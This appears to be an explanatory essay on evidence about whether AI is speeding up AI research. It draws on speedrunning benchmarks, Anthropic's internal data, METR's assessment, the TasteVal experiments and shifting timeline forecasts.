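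*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 records from the modded-nanogpt speed contest into tasks. In each task, an agent received the training program behind one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Some agents got no hints, while others got a description of the human improvement as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper.

The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. If one record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes would score 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. With all three kinds of hint, the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged about 46%. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because they introduced bugs when they tried complicated changes.

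Zhao and colleagues also had the best agent build each improvement on its own earlier code, as a researcher would. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

This is stronger evidence than Karpathy's for his claim that models "don't fully know" published techniques. Nobody was judging the agents' style, and the hints described the changes they had to make, yet they recovered less than half of the gain. But the models dated from early 2025, and this weakness shrank a great deal within a year. By March 2026 an agent had copied features from this same contest into nanochat, and other agents had shared credit for some of the contest's records.

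### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes in detail how the company uses agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

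Many of Anthropic's staff would have agreed with Karpathy in October 2025. They thought Claude's code was worse than human code late that year and about as good by mid-2026. They judged the code by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it, which is close to Karpathy's standard for nanochat. But these assessments combine training code with everything else Anthropic writes, so they don't show how well Claude handles the unusual parts.

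Another Anthropic test is closer to nanochat. With each new model, the company gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Karpathy's agent started from code he had already tuned and cut training time by 11%.

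People choose the goal and the measure of success in that test, as Karpathy did for autoresearch. Anthropic says Claude can find its own method once it has a goal, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Anthropic sells Claude and so has a reason to present it well, but it also supplied most of the caveats here.

### Why more code is not the same as faster research

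Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring any research result forward by four years.

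Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff gave up AI and did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

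Even a real speed-up in coding speeds up a whole project by less. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of research time and becomes ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 3 days of coding and the same 70 days of other work, so it finishes only 1.37 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the project would finish only 1.43 times faster. To double the pace, researchers would also have to cut the other 70 days to 47.

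### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

A better test of the nanochat argument is whether models are improving faster overall. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had become less confident in this judgement because its models were becoming too capable for its most concrete tests.

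METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

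The doubling rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

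Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had little financial reason to favour the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though it does accept access to the models and free use of them.

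METR's staff leaned towards a faster pace than Anthropic had acknowledged. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Anthropic told prospective shareholders this autumn that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

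METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that agents help only with boilerplate. If coding took 30% of research time, even instant coding would fall well short of doubling the pace. Either coding takes up far more than 30% of the work at Anthropic, or AI is also helping with the rest. The low end of METR's range, however, is consistent with a modest gain from coding alone.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

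In February 2026, Karpathy's eight agents coded well but designed poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experimental design separately from coding. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each task set the standard.

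Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, which is equivalent to needing about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks, but even the low end of its 95% interval (1.15 to 4.37) puts the model ahead.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Karpathy also dated the improvement in coding agents to that December. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, scored only 0.14 on four of the tasks, so the best expert could match it with about a seventh of the computing. These results make Karpathy's poor opinion of his agents' experiments in February believable, but out of date by the autumn.

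The quality of the models' best solutions, regardless of the computing used, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months without accelerating. The models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result but have not gone much further beyond it.

They are also still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Autoresearch had the same problem when it kept a change of seed as an improvement.

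Every task also came with a quick, reliable score, which laboratory researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts might also have slowed down if they had tried this version.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI submissions. None contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined known techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a technique. The experts did well on these problems without original ideas, though such ideas may matter a great deal to AI research.

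TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, and Anthropic's evidence on research judgement mostly does too. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents working on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

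Anthropic then looked at smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in the wrong direction, and asked various models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Using only moments when the researcher had chosen badly favored the models, though. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may be useful for a second opinion, but these results don't support leaving the decision to it when a researcher is doing well.

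### What still limits the pace

In September 2026, Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, and published their answers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought progress gets held up wherever a model has poor judgement or can't check its own work. A model may write far more code than a person, he said, but that "doesn't make you 100X more productive". Beren Millidge, of the model developer Zyphra, described a future in which AI masters everything people can turn into a benchmark but keeps falling short in real use, though he thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that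 could run on a chip. If they are far off, even millions of AI researchers might not bring an explosion.

Karpathy's argument from October 2025 survives in a better form in Schulman's point. Karpathy's agents had misread his code, whereas Schulman accepts that models write plenty of code and thinks the problem lies in judgement and checking. TasteVal supports him on checking, but it suggests that judgement is becoming less of an obstacle, at least where success is easy to measure.

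Human review is another limit. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people could not review it fast enough, so the company now has Claude read every proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

Computing power also limits research. Researchers can have ideas much faster than they can test them, since each test occupies GPUs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company therefore has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that AI itself accounts for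 less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once one counts the extra computing.

This would make METR's 80% too high, but wouldn't reduce the acceleration. It matters more for the future, because a laboratory that cannot get more chips would gain less from better agents.

Anthropic responds to doubts about judgement by arguing that great ideas are rare in AI. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that research would keep speeding up even if people still chose every research direction, because each person could steer much more work. That seems right until reviewing capacity or computing power runs out.

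METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check METR's finding on the point most in dispute.

### How the forecasts moved

AI 2027's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, when they had more data.

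By then, forecast dates had begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasting model relied on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers, and the forecast dates hardly changed.

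METR's assessment of Anthropic led forecasters to change their timelines sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

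They calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They published quickly and could not say with confidence why their model had been so wrong. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the new dates, so the forecast is not independent support for it. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, much of the revision is unjustified.

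Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Patel, who first linked nanochat to slow automation, was among those who revised their views after METR's assessment. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

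In May 2026, before any of this came out and seven months after his complaint about nanochat, Karpathy joined Anthropic to build its team for speeding up pretraining research with Claude. He evidently thinks the work is promising enough to spend his time on, which fits his March comment about every leading laboratory adopting the method behind autoresearch. The move does not show that he has given up his ten-year estimate for AGI, which covered far more than AI research. He would also have little reason to build a team if he thought Claude could already do this research unaided.
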